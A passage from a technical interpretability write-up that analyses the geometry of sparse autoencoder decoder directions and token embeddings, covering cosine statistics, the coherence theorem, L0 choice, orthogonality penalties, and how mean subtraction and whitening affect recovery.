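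Differences between models probably account for much of the remaining conflict. The strongest measured shifts are in small models with a shared matrix, whereas Liu and colleagues include large models and the Pythia family. A noisy trend over a wide range of widths can also obscure a few matrices whose overlaps are several times 1/d. GPT-2 small is a useful test case because it has the same architecture as the small models with the strong shift. But Liu and colleagues do not separate the offset from the rest of the overlap, so their results can't show whether the released GPT-2 has a similar shift.

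To test whether the cone in a particular matrix is just a common shift, we can compute the mean squared cosine between rows before and after subtracting the mean row. If only the second value is close to 1/d, the cone is almost entirely a common shift. If both are much larger than 1/d, the rows are concentrated in other directions too. For an output matrix, the second value is the better guide to interference between tokens, because the softmax cancels the common shift.

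### Close pairs in recent models

The average can also look ideal even when individual tokens have very close neighbours. Shravan compared the input matrices of six recent models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-1B, DeepSeek-V3-Base, GPT-OSS-120B and SmolLM2-135M. After subtracting the mean row, the nearest neighbours of a word were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark. Even in DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the five nearest neighbours of "run" were all variants of this kind rather than related words such as "running", "runner" or "ran".

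Such pairs barely affect the mean squared cosine. Suppose each of 262,144 tokens has five neighbours at cosine 0.5 and is otherwise randomly placed in 2,304 dimensions. The neighbours raise the mean squared cosine by only about 1%, but with them the coherence theorem guarantees recovery only when a single feature is active. A token matrix can therefore match the 1/d trend and still be a poor dictionary by the theorem's standard.

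That is less of a problem for the model itself, which predicts only one token at a time. Two unit-length rows with cosine 0.5 are still a distance of 1 apart, so a hidden state that points along their difference can easily separate "run" from "Run". It is more of a problem for anyone reading several tokens from one hidden state, particularly if variants of the same word tend to be active together.

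The six models also differ greatly in anisotropy. Shravan found GPT-OSS-120B to be about 60 times as anisotropic as the next-highest model, so it is unsafe to assume that a new model's token matrix resembles that of another model, even one from the same period.

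## Measuring the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders

The decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder are estimates of the columns of W, so the limits on coherence and interference apply to them directly. But a high cosine between two decoder directions is harder to interpret than one between two token vectors, because it may reflect the arrangement of features in the language model or be a side effect of the autoencoder's training.

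### How to take the measurement

1. Run the autoencoder on a few million tokens and record how often each unit is active. Drop the dead units, which are never active and so contribute to no reconstruction.
2. Scale each remaining direction to length 1. Do not subtract the mean direction.
3. Compute the Gram matrix in blocks. For 65,536 directions the full table would fill about 17 gigabytes, but the cosines of 4,096 directions with all the others fit in one. From each block, keep a histogram, the running sums of the cosines and their squares, and each direction's largest cosine with any other.
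4. Report the mean, the mean square, the fraction of pairs beyond a few cutoffs such as ±0.1 and ±0.3, and the distribution of nearest-neighbour cosines.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same number of random directions in the same number of dimensions.

For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the results should be close to these:

| Statistic | Random directions |
|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0 |
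| Mean absolute cosine | 0.0166 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.00043 |
| Pairs beyond ±0.1 | about 200 of 134 million |
| Pairs beyond ±0.2 | none |
| Average nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.083 |

No single row is enough. If every direction had one partner at cosine 0.9, the average nearest-neighbour cosine would rise to 0.9, but the mean squared cosine would rise by only about 11% and the mean absolute cosine by 0.3%.

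The measurement is worth repeating for the most active units alone, because an average over all units gives them almost no weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 units. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active units supplied 7.8% of the total activity on an input, and in some they supplied over 30%. The units with the largest shares were also more likely to have near-copies elsewhere in the dictionary.

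Decoder cosines also describe interference only when features are read by taking dot products with the decoder directions. An autoencoder's encoder has separate weights, so interference in its readings depends on the dot products between encoder and decoder directions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of only 0.57 between a unit's encoder and decoder directions, with lower values for units with closer neighbours. This makes sense because an encoder direction perpendicular to a neighbour's decoder direction picks up no interference from it. Avoiding a single neighbour at cosine 0.5 in this way would lower the encoder–decoder cosine to 0.87. Reaching 0.57 would take a single neighbour at 0.82, so many smaller overlaps probably contribute too. Anyone using the encoder's readings therefore also needs the table of encoder–decoder dot products.

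### Trained dictionaries compared with random directions

The blog post *Feature Geometry* made this comparison for the Gemma Scope autoencoders, with 16,384 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, by counting cosines beyond ±0.1. The trained dictionaries had heavier tails than random directions, especially in the middle layers, and were closer to random in the first and last layers. The post shows the sizes of the tails only in plots. It also describes scaling the columns of a random matrix whose rows are the directions. This may be a wording error, but if the post did scale the columns, the random dot products would be about seven times too small, which would exaggerate the contrast. The figure of about 200 random pairs in the table above is a safer baseline.

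The post also compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. After instruction tuning, the directions were slightly less evenly spread in layers 9 and 31 and considerably more evenly spread in layer 20. These results can't be compared directly with those for the 2B model, because random directions are less likely to exceed a fixed cutoff in a wider model. In the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions, a random dictionary of the same size would usually have no pair with a cosine similarity beyond ±0.1.

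The post attributes the overlap between feature directions in the middle layers to the model combining low-level features there. This is plausible, but it assumes that the autoencoders are equally good at every layer. If more features are active in the middle layers than the autoencoders allow for, the autoencoders could produce the same pattern.

The autoencoder in an open replication of early autoencoder work took its input from a 2,048-dimensional layer of neurons inside a feed-forward network. The directions of units active on more than one token in 10,000 had a mean cosine of 0.0026 and a variance of 0.002, compared with a variance of 0.0005 for random directions. The mean is negligible, so the mean squared cosine is also 0.002 and the effective number of dimensions is 1/0.002 = 500 out of 2,048.

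For a dot-product readout with k = 50 independent active features of strength 1, the standard deviation of the interference is √(50 × 0.002) ≈ 0.32. For random directions it would be √(50/2,048) ≈ 0.16. If the interference is roughly normal and the threshold is 0.5, an inactive feature gives a false positive about 5.7% of the time, compared with 0.07% for random directions. To reduce the standard deviation to 0.16, the number of active features would have to fall from 50 to 12.

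The normal approximation may be wrong, because a variance of 0.002 can arise in different ways. The directions might spread evenly over about 500 dimensions, or they might be random except for 0.6% of pairs with cosine similarity 0.5. In the first case practically no pair would exceed 0.3, so the fraction of pairs above that value would distinguish the two cases. The result also concerns neurons, whose activation function favours particular coordinates, so it may not hold for hidden states, although it persisted after the removal of directions concentrated on a few neurons.

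A fourfold excess is much larger than the excess of at most 20% that Borobia and colleagues found in released decoders. But they measured an average, and frequently active units read with plain dot products are a harder case.

A mean cosine near zero only rules out a shared offset among decoder directions. It doesn't show that they are nearly perpendicular or spread almost uniformly. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) draws that stronger conclusion from a mean cosine of 0.0007 for 4,608 directions in 1,152 dimensions, in models of gene activity in single cells. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) averages absolute cosines instead and finds that they fall as the dimension rises. The same happens with random directions, whose mean absolute cosine is about 0.8/√d in d dimensions.

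*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that directions in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models are approximately orthogonal under a modified inner product, w_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹w_j, which stretches the space until the dictionary fills every dimension equally. If the stretched directions have equal lengths, their mean squared cosine equals the square of the Welch bound, however uneven the original dictionary was, so a low average is close to automatic. Duplicates would still be detectable, because identical directions stay identical after stretching.

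The largest dictionaries with published nearest-neighbour cosines have 65,536 directions each. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained them for *OrtSAE* on layer 20 of two language models, with an average of 70 active units per input. The ReLU version keeps activity low with a penalty. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, and Matryoshka builds a nested series of dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input. OrtSAE, their own method, adds a penalty on similar directions. The last row of the table is calculated for random directions.

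| Dictionary | Average nearest-neighbour cosine, Gemma 2 2B | Same, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.549 | 0.517 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.327 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.107 |
| Random directions | about 0.09 | about 0.07 |

The figures are nearly the same for the two language models but differ by a factor of five between training methods, so much of what a nearest-neighbour cosine measures comes from the autoencoder.

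The largest cosine in a dictionary is at least as large as the average nearest-neighbour cosine, so for the BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma, the coherence theorem can guarantee recovery of only one active feature, although the autoencoder uses 70. The effect on typical inputs may be small if close neighbours are rarely active together. In 2,304 dimensions, the squared cosines between one random direction and 65,535 others add up to about 28, and a single neighbour with a cosine of 0.354 adds only 0.13.

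### Why two decoder directions may be similar

The most interesting possibility is that the language model's own feature directions are similar. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues tested when this happens, using small autoencoders that compress lists of which words occur in a passage. The features are 10,000 specific words, so their true directions are known. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, which is also normally used to train language models.

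Words in a cluster improve one another's reconstruction. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but it did much better on real passages. In 81% of the passages containing the word, interference from the other words improved its reconstruction. In a case like this, a high cosine correctly reflects how the network stores its features.

The other explanations involve failures of the autoencoder, most of which result from rewarding it for using few units. If red things and squares often occur together, the autoencoder earns more of this reward by using a single "red square" unit than by using one unit for each. Korznikov and colleagues call this feature composition, and the 2024 essay *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* made an early version of the argument. If the directions for "red" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally,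 the combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them.

Absorption produces a similar overlap. Suppose one unit represents "starts with E" and another represents "elephant". Every elephant token starts with E, so the autoencoder can activate one fewer unit by adding the "starts with E" direction to the "elephant" direction and leaving the "starts with E" unit off for that word. The two decoder directions become similar, and the "starts with E" unit has an exception that its label doesn't reflect.

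Splitting depends on the size of the dictionary. Where a small dictionary has one unit for a general topic, a larger one may have several for its subtopics. The directions of these units overlap because the subtopics have something in common, but unlike true duplicates, the units represent different things.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) matched units between Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer. Pairs of units that were each other's nearest neighbours had a median cosine of 0.854, or an angle of about 31 degrees, and 34.7% of the pairs were above 0.90. Two units in the same dictionary with a cosine of 0.85 are therefore as close as separate estimates of what is presumably one feature usually are.

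A cosine threshold can't identify duplicates by itself. If the directions for the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.87, so January and February would look like duplicates. Units with nearly identical directions can also respond to different inputs. In two comparisons from *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, matched pairs with median cosines of 0.90 and 0.87 had their strongest activation at the same token only 42.7% and 38.8% of the time.

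The 0.854 also gives a rough idea of how much estimation error lowers measured cosines. If the errors in two estimates of the same direction are independent and equally large, each estimate has a cosine of √0.854 ≈ 0.92 with the true direction. Such errors would multiply the cosine between two different features by 0.854 on average, so a true cosine of 0.5 would appear as about 0.43. Errors that the dictionaries share, such as absorption, can increase the measured cosine instead.

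The decoder alone is not enough to tell the causes apart. The table lists a practical check for each. The last cause, a wrong sparsity setting, needs a longer explanation.

| Cause of a high cosine | What to check |
|---|---|
| Features that really share a direction | The pair stays close across training runs, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings |
| Splitting | Both units match the same unit in a smaller dictionary and divide its inputs between them |
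| Absorption | The general unit is off on particular inputs where it should be on |
| Composition | The unit's direction is close to a sum of other units' directions, and it is active only when all of their features are present |
| Duplicates | The units respond to interchangeable inputs, and merging them barely affects the reconstruction |
| Wrong sparsity setting | Cosines fall across the whole dictionary after retraining with a different setting |

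Some evidence supports using stability as a test. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* predicts that if a model has a fixed set of basic features, larger autoencoders should recover a growing set of stable ones, and it finds this pattern in two large embedding models. But stability is not proof, because an error that every autoencoder makes for the same reason would also be stable.

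If features share directions because they occur together, pairs of units that are often active together should have higher cosines. The single-cell study found almost no such effect, with cosines within groups of co-active units only 0.075 standard deviations higher than cosines between groups. Even a strong effect would not have shown that the language model shares directions in this way, because an autoencoder with too few active units produces the same pattern.

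### The wrong number of active units

The person who trains an autoencoder chooses how many units may be active on an average input, a number called L0. Researchers usually treat this choice as a trade-off in which a lower L0 makes a reconstruction easier to interpret but less accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an autoencoder with the wrong one learns the wrong directions.

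Their simplest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two active at once. One of the five is positively correlated with each of the others. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions exactly. With L0 set to 1.8, its directions moved away from the correct ones, even though training started there. Each of the other four units gained a component along the correlated feature. This component was negative when the correlation was negative, and absent when the correlation was zero.

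A small calculation from the paper shows why. Suppose feature 1 is active alone on 40% of inputs, features 1 and 2 are active together on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. Each active feature has strength 1, and only one unit may be active at a time. If that unit's direction is exactly feature 1, it misses feature 2 whenever both are active, and the average squared error is 0.4. If the direction mixes features 1 and 2 in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, the error is slightly above zero when both are active and about 0.31 when feature 1 is alone. The average falls to 0.154, so training favours the mixture because it minimises this error.

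Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result for perpendicular features. If some inputs have more active features than the autoencoder is allowed to use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Their proof omits the autoencoder's biases, and without them, adding a positive component of another feature always reduces the error. The proof therefore doesn't explain the negative components or why uncorrelated features don't mix. The bias probably explains both, because it can supply each feature's average contribution, leaving the units to absorb only the correlated part.

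A larger simulation had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At L0 = 5 every unit mixed features, but at L0 = 18 many units were still correct. The trained autoencoder at L0 = 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions and the same L0 had 4.88, so comparing autoencoders by reconstruction error at equal sparsity can favour the wrong dictionary. Lowering L0 gradually from 20 to 11 during training still led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many units wrong.

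Mixing can be detected from the decoder directions. If two directions contain amounts γ_i and γ_j of the same extra feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is γ_iγ_j. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose the mean absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions as a guide for choosing L0. In the 50-feature simulation, this mean was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when they squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, which forces them to overlap. For an autoencoder with only 25 units, the minimum was near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average.

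They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 units on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. The mean absolute cosine had a clear minimum for Llama. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0, dropped, then stayed nearly flat over a wide range. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200. Classifiers that used only a few units also performed best there, averaged over more than 100 tasks. In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, in which each unit learns its own activation threshold.

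The agreement with the classifiers is the best evidence that the measure works outside simulations, because the classifiers provide a separate check on the units. Since some curves are so flat, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low. A single L0 may not suit every unit. At L0 = 750, some units in layer 12 seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. Their attempt to adjust L0 automatically during training worked well in simulations but needed a lot of tuning on real models.

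The signal is also small. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of 0.0166. If every unit contained the same extra feature with γ = 0.1, the mean would rise only to about 0.0185. Duplicates barely change the mean, as the example of partners at 0.9 showed, so a low value does not rule them out.

A more basic problem is that the simulated features are either perpendicular or overlap only because there are too few dimensions for all of them to be perpendicular. If a language model gives related features similar directions, as in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues, the correct dictionary has a higher mean absolute cosine than an artificially spread-out one. The mean absolute cosine may then not be lowest at the true L0.

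If the estimate of about 200 is right, most released autoencoders use too few active units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the open-source autoencoders they listed had an L0 below 100. Some of the heavy tails in published dictionaries may therefore come from mixing, and retraining at a higher L0 would test this. A true value near 200 would also make recovery harder, because with 200 active features of equal strength, even random directions in 2,304 dimensions would give interference with a standard deviation of 0.29.

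### Penalties that push directions apart

The OrtSAE method of Korznikov and colleagues trains an autoencoder to keep the cosines between its decoder directions small by adding a penalty to the usual loss. At each step it divides the directions at random into chunks of fixed size, such as eight chunks of 8,192 for 65,536 directions. It then finds each direction's largest cosine with any other in the same chunk, and the penalty is the average of the squares of these cosines. Because the chunk size is fixed, the computation grows in proportion to the number of directions rather than its square. Any pair shares a chunk in only about one step in eight, but over many steps the penalty reaches every pair. Computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well.

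On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the penalty cut the average nearest-neighbour cosine from 0.354 to 0.112, close to the random value. Reconstruction worsened slightly, with the share of variance explained falling from 0.843 to 0.836. The measured absorption rate fell from 0.220 to 0.095. The score rose from 0.308 to 0.322 on a test that removes a misleading association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession. Other tests of how well units isolate single concepts showed little difference.

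Korznikov and colleagues also report that composition fell from 0.490 to 0.340, but this result is partly circular. They measure composition by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the decoder directions and recording how much of the directions' variance it explains. Nearly perpendicular directions are hard for a small dictionary to compress whether or not they represent single concepts, so random directions would presumably score very well on this measure. The absorption result is stronger evidence because that test checks whether units respond to the inputs they should.

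Small cosines do not seem to be the whole explanation even there. Matryoshka had a higher nearest-neighbour cosine than OrtSAE (0.148) but much less absorption (0.015), though it also explained a lower share of variance (0.811). The main experiments also used an L0 between 25 and 130, below the value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider correct for Gemma, so the penalty might be suppressing a symptom of too few active units.

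Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use a penalty for a different purpose. They want to change one feature inside a model without disturbing the rest, so at each training step they penalise the squared dot products among 1,024 randomly chosen decoder directions. After training, they freeze the decoder, insert the autoencoder into Gemma 2 2B so that all information passes through it, and fine-tune the language model around it. They then swap the unit for one first name with that for another while the model solves arithmetic problems. The new name appeared in the output 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one, and accuracy did not change significantly.

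Two measures of side effects improved much less. At the strongest penalty, the shift in which units were active fell from 0.222 to 0.214, and at both weaker penalties it was larger than with no penalty. More importantly, fine-tuning had adapted the language model to the new directions, so the experiment shows that a model can function with nearly perpendicular directions, but not that the original Gemma has them.

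The main objection to these penalties is that they may erase real structure. Prieto and colleagues don't discuss the penalties, but their results suggest this problem. Suppose two features have true directions 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5. A strong penalty might turn each estimate outwards by 15 degrees to make the pair perpendicular. Feature 1's true direction would then have a cosine of 0.26 with the estimate for feature 2. When only feature 1 is active, the autoencoder can either activate the second unit, which is a false positive, or keep it off and lose 7% of the input's squared length. With the true directions, a single unit would reconstruct the input exactly.

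The perpendicular estimates have one advantage, because a plain dot product with the true direction of feature 2 would return 0.5, an even larger error than 0.26. A penalty can therefore reduce the error of a simple readout while making the dictionary less accurate. Testing whether the language model's own features permit recovery requires the accurate dictionary, and a penalised one is likely to make recovery look easier than it is.

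The "Queen" example of Korznikov and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide which dictionary is right, because different descriptions of a model's features can produce the same hidden state. An ordinary autoencoder had a unit that was active only on the word "Queen". Its direction was close to a sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for that word and one for royal titles in general. OrtSAE has undone an absorption if the language model stores royalty as a separate feature that is present whenever "Queen" appears, but it has split one feature into two if the model just has a "Queen" direction that lies near its other royal directions.

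More selective penalties are designed to avoid this damage. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises a direction if a small second dictionary can rebuild it from a few entries, rather than for being close to any one neighbour. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises the dot products between one unit's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. This reduces interference in the readout but lets decoder directions be similar, as long as the encoder can separate them.

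In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) penalise only pairs of units that are active on the same input and whose cosine exceeds a margin. This targets redundant units, but also the pairs most likely to benefit from constructive interference. Their method recovered the true directions almost perfectly in 16 simulated settings. However, those directions were random, so the simulations contained no related features that the penalty could separate by mistake.

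Average reconstruction error is not a sensitive test for such mistakes, because a dictionary with 65,536 units can often compensate for a distorted pair by activating an extra unit, and the pair may be active on very few inputs. A better test is to train two dictionaries, one with the penalty and one without, find the pairs that are close in the unpenalised one, and compare the reconstruction error and number of active units on the inputs where those pairs occur. If the penalised dictionary needs more units to reach the same error, the original pair probably described those inputs better.

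## Deciding what a narrow cone says about feature directions

Researchers observe a narrow cone among hidden states, but the limits on recovery apply to the feature directions, which are the columns of W. The superposition formula relates the two, and from it we can work out that a cone is weak evidence about the feature directions. The usual corrections for a cone can also change the measured angles between these directions without changing which inputs a decoder could recover.

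### What the cosine between two hidden states contains

Take two hidden states, h = b + Wx and h′ = b + Wx′. Their dot product is

h · h′ = ‖b‖² + b · Wx + b · Wx′ + xᵀGx′

where G = WᵀW is the Gram matrix. The cosines between feature directions appear only in the last term, where the two lists of coefficients weight them. The cosine between h and h′ therefore mixes the offset, the active features and the dictionary.

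Let x̄ be the average list of coefficients. Over independent pairs, the dot product averages ‖m‖², where m = b + Wx̄ is the mean hidden state. The squared length averages ‖m‖² + V, where V is the total variance of the hidden states. If their lengths don't vary much, then

mean cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + V)

V is the sum of Cov(x_i, x_j)G_ij over all i and j. If the features are uncorrelated, only the terms with i = j remain, so V is the sum of the coefficients' variances. The angles between feature directions can then affect the mean cosine only through Wx̄.

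To see how large that effect can be, suppose that b is zero and the whole cone comes from the dictionary. Let k features be active on average, each with strength 1, and let all features be equally common. If the average cosine between feature directions is a, then ‖Wx̄‖² is about k²a and V is about k, which gives

mean cosine ≈ ka / (1 + ka)

With k = 50, a mean cosine of 0.6 between hidden states requires an average cosine of only 0.03 between feature directions, and a mean cosine of 0.885 requires 0.15. Hidden states form a much narrower cone than feature directions do because the small component that the directions share adds up over the 50 active features, while their other components largely cancel.

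These values of a still matter for a readout that takes plain dot products. In 2,304 dimensions, an average cosine of 0.03 would raise the standard deviation of the interference from 0.15 to 0.26. An average of 0.15 would raise it to about 1.1, which is more than the signal from an active feature. But if the cone comes from b, the interference doesn't change.

We can't tell from the mean hidden state which case applies, because b and Wx̄ appear in it only as a sum. The variance along the mean direction is more informative. If the feature directions share a component, every change in the number of active features moves the hidden state along it. With k = 50 and a = 0.03, the variance along the shared direction is 1.5, compared with 0.02 along a typical direction. A constant offset adds no variance. A large variance along the mean direction therefore suggests a shared component but doesn't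 prove it, because an always-active feature whose strength varies would also produce it.

Once we subtract the offset, the cosine mostly measures how many active features two inputs share. Suppose each input has 50 active features of strength 1, the feature directions are random, and the two inputs share five features. The shared features contribute 5 to the dot product, and the other 2,495 pairs contribute a random sum with a standard deviation of about 1. Each input's squared length is about 50, so the cosine is 0.10 ± 0.02.

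### The same features with different similarities

The mixing of features and dictionary also affects comparisons between models. A common method, representational similarity analysis, computes the similarity of every pair of inputs in each model and then correlates the two sets of similarities. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the number of inputs grows, this correlation approaches the cosine between the two models' Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector. Linear centred kernel alignment, another popular measure, has the same limit.

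If two models store the same n features along independent random directions in d dimensions, the score is about d/(d + n), or roughly d/n when n is much larger than d. With 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, it would be 0.12. Both dictionaries would hold the same features and be equally good for recovery, but judging by the score, the models would seem to have little in common.

Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched the formula. They also showed that the measure can rank pairs of models wrongly. Two models that shared only some of their features could score higher than two models with identical features if the second pair represented its features in fewer dimensions. When Liu, Issa and colleagues recovered the features first and compared those instead, the score stayed close to 1 as long as recovery was possible.

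The proof assumes that the coefficients have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation, so it does not cover cones. The evidence from trained models is also weaker than the evidence from simulations. For most of 630 pairs of layers from two families of image models, the features that an autoencoder found in one layer predicted the other layer's vectors better than the first layer's raw vectors did. But those autoencoders were trained to reconstruct both layers from either one, so part of that advantage came from the training.

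### A cone without overlap, and overlap without a cone

Hidden states can lie in a narrow cone without their feature directions overlapping, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model has 2,304 perpendicular feature directions in 2,304 dimensions. One feature is always active with a coefficient of √450 ≈ 21.2, and each input also activates 50 of the others with a coefficient of 1. Every hidden state then has squared length 500. The permanent feature contributes 450 to the dot product of any two hidden states, and other shared features add about 1 on average, so the mean cosine is 0.90. A typical hidden state is 18 degrees from the shared direction. But the dictionary's coherence is zero, and plain dot products recover every coefficient exactly.

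This still holds when we add superposition. We can keep the permanent feature and place 16,383 random directions in the 2,303 dimensions perpendicular to it. The cone is just as narrow, and we can recover the other features as well as we can recover random directions without a cone.

Feature directions can overlap without the hidden states forming a cone. One example starts with 2,304 perpendicular axes, grouped into 1,152 planes of two axes each, and adds a second copy of the axes, rotated by 18.2 degrees within each plane. This gives 4,608 feature directions, each with a partner at cosine 0.95. If the features are active independently and equally often, with coefficients equally likely to be positive or negative, the hidden states have a mean cosine of zero and exactly the same variance in every direction. Every measure of isotropy based on their mean or covariance therefore gives a perfect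 score.

With a largest cosine of 0.95, the coherence theorem guarantees recovery of only one active feature. The guarantee can't be extended to two here, because each plane contains four feature directions, and any two of them can produce any vector in the plane. If two features from the same plane are active with unknown strengths, the hidden state doesn't determine which two they are. With 50 active features on average, this happens on about 55% of inputs.

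So we can't tell whether recovery will succeed from the presence or absence of a cone alone. But if the coefficients are nonnegative, a dictionary with a substantial shared component must produce a cone unless b happens to cancel it. A near-zero mean cosine therefore makes a strong shared component unlikely, though it doesn't rule out close pairs of feature directions.

### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting the mean hidden state m gives h − m = W(x − x̄). This leaves the dictionary W unchanged, so it can't make the feature directions more or less orthogonal. It only removes the cone's effect on the cosines between hidden states.

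However, the recovery algorithms start from h − b, not h − m, and the two differ by the constant vector Wx̄. This constant shifts each feature's reading by a fixed amount, so a readout with a separate threshold for each feature can correct for it. For example, a feature that is active at strength 1 on 90% of inputs gives a reading of about 0.1 when active and −0.9 when inactive after m is subtracted, and a threshold of −0.4 separates the two.

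Orthogonal matching pursuit is more sensitive to the choice of offset because it treats everything in its input as a sum of a few feature directions. Subtracting m instead of b introduces an error with the same length as Wx̄. For 16,384 random directions with 50 active on average, that length is only 0.4, compared with about 7 for the sum of the active features. But if the directions have an average cosine of 0.03, the error has length 8.7 and the sum about 11, so the error is more than three-quarters as large as the signal. For such a decoder, it is safer to subtract the offset that an autoencoder has learned together with its directions.

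### Removing the leading directions

Mu and Viswanath subtract the mean and then also remove the few directions along which word vectors vary most, about one for every 100 dimensions. In the five sets of English word vectors they examined, the length of the mean vector was between a quarter and just over half the average length of a word vector. Removing three directions from word2vec raised the partition-function ratio from 0.7 to 0.95, and removing two from GloVe raised it from 0.065 to 0.6. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity improved in 13 of 14 comparisons.

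The first two removed directions largely encode how common a word is. That information interferes with judging whether two words have similar meanings, but it may be a feature that a researcher wants to recover.

Unlike subtracting the mean, removing directions changes the dictionary, because every feature direction loses its component along them. For a random feature direction in 2,304 dimensions, removing 23 directions reduces its squared length by only 1% and barely changes its cosines. The step mainly affects features that lie mostly along a removed direction, or that differ from another feature only along one. Suppose w_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and w_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.28. If we remove the first axis, both become (0, 0.8), and no decoder can distinguish them.

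Removing leading directions makes sense when a known nuisance, such as a massive activation, lies along them. The researcher should first check how much of each decoder direction's squared length this would remove. Units that would lose a large share need separate treatment.

### Offsets that an autoencoder's bias can and cannot absorb

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need centred data. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain why in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose we add a constant vector t to every hidden state. If we also add t to the decoder's constant c and subtract the encoder's response to t from the encoder's constants, every unit's activity and the reconstruction error stay the same. The best decoder directions are therefore the same however large the offset is. Centring can still make training easier, because the autoencoder doesn't have to learn the offset.

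A single constant can account for only one offset, however. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the values of rogue dimensions often depend on whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the text. The first position therefore has an offset of its own, and some punctuation may have one too. An autoencoder trained on all tokens has to use extra units to represent the differences between these offsets. Those units are easy to mistake for features of the text, and because their coefficients are large, small errors in their directions distort the readings of other features. Excluding the first position, or subtracting a separate mean for each group of tokens, avoids the problem.

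An offset that changes in length causes a similar problem. Suppose each hidden state is s(b + Wx), where s is an overall scale that varies by 5% between tokens. If b has squared length 450, as in the cone example, the part that the bias misses has a typical length of about 1.06, similar to an ordinary feature at strength 1. Rescaling the hidden states to equal length before training reduces this only if their length varies mainly because of s. Length also depends on the number of active features, and if that causes most of the variation, rescaling adds variation to the offset.

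### What an invertible map preserves

Standardising and whitening are both invertible linear maps. Whitening standardises the hidden states after a rotation chosen so that they end up with variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between perpendicular directions.

Applying an invertible matrix A to the centred hidden states replaces each direction w_i with Aw_i and leaves the coefficients alone. Any linear dependence survives, because

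Σ z_j Aw_j = A(Σ z_j w_j)

and A sends only the zero vector to zero. The smallest dependent set of columns therefore has the same size before and after, so the spark is unchanged. Yi and Tan (2015), in *Invariance of the spark, NSP order and RIP order under elementary transformations*, state this formally. Without noise, the same inputs are recoverable in either set of coordinates.

Coherence, however, can change when a coordinate is rescaled. Take two unit vectors that both have 0.1 as their first coordinate and whose remaining components are perpendicular. Their cosine is 0.1² = 0.01. Multiplying the first coordinate by 30 makes it 3 in both vectors. Their dot product is then 9 and their squared lengths are 9.99, so their cosine is 0.90. If every pair in a dictionary had these cosines, the coherence theorem would guarantee recovery of up to 50 active features before the rescaling and only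 one after it, although the same inputs are recoverable in both cases.

Conversely, a researcher whose dictionary fails the coherence theorem's condition can apply any invertible map and compute the coherence again. If the transformed dictionary passes for some k, then no two inputs with at most k active features share a hidden state in the original coordinates either. The relevant guarantee is therefore the best one over all invertible maps, although the Welch bound still limits it.

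The restricted isometry constant also depends on the coordinates. *Resilient Optimal Estimation Using Measurement Prior* (2019) notes that an invertible map can change the constant dramatically without changing the noiseless recovery problem. Yi and Tan list the restricted isometry property as an invariant, but their version accepts any constant below 1. The guarantee for basis pursuit needs a constant below 0.414, and an invertible map can easily break that condition.

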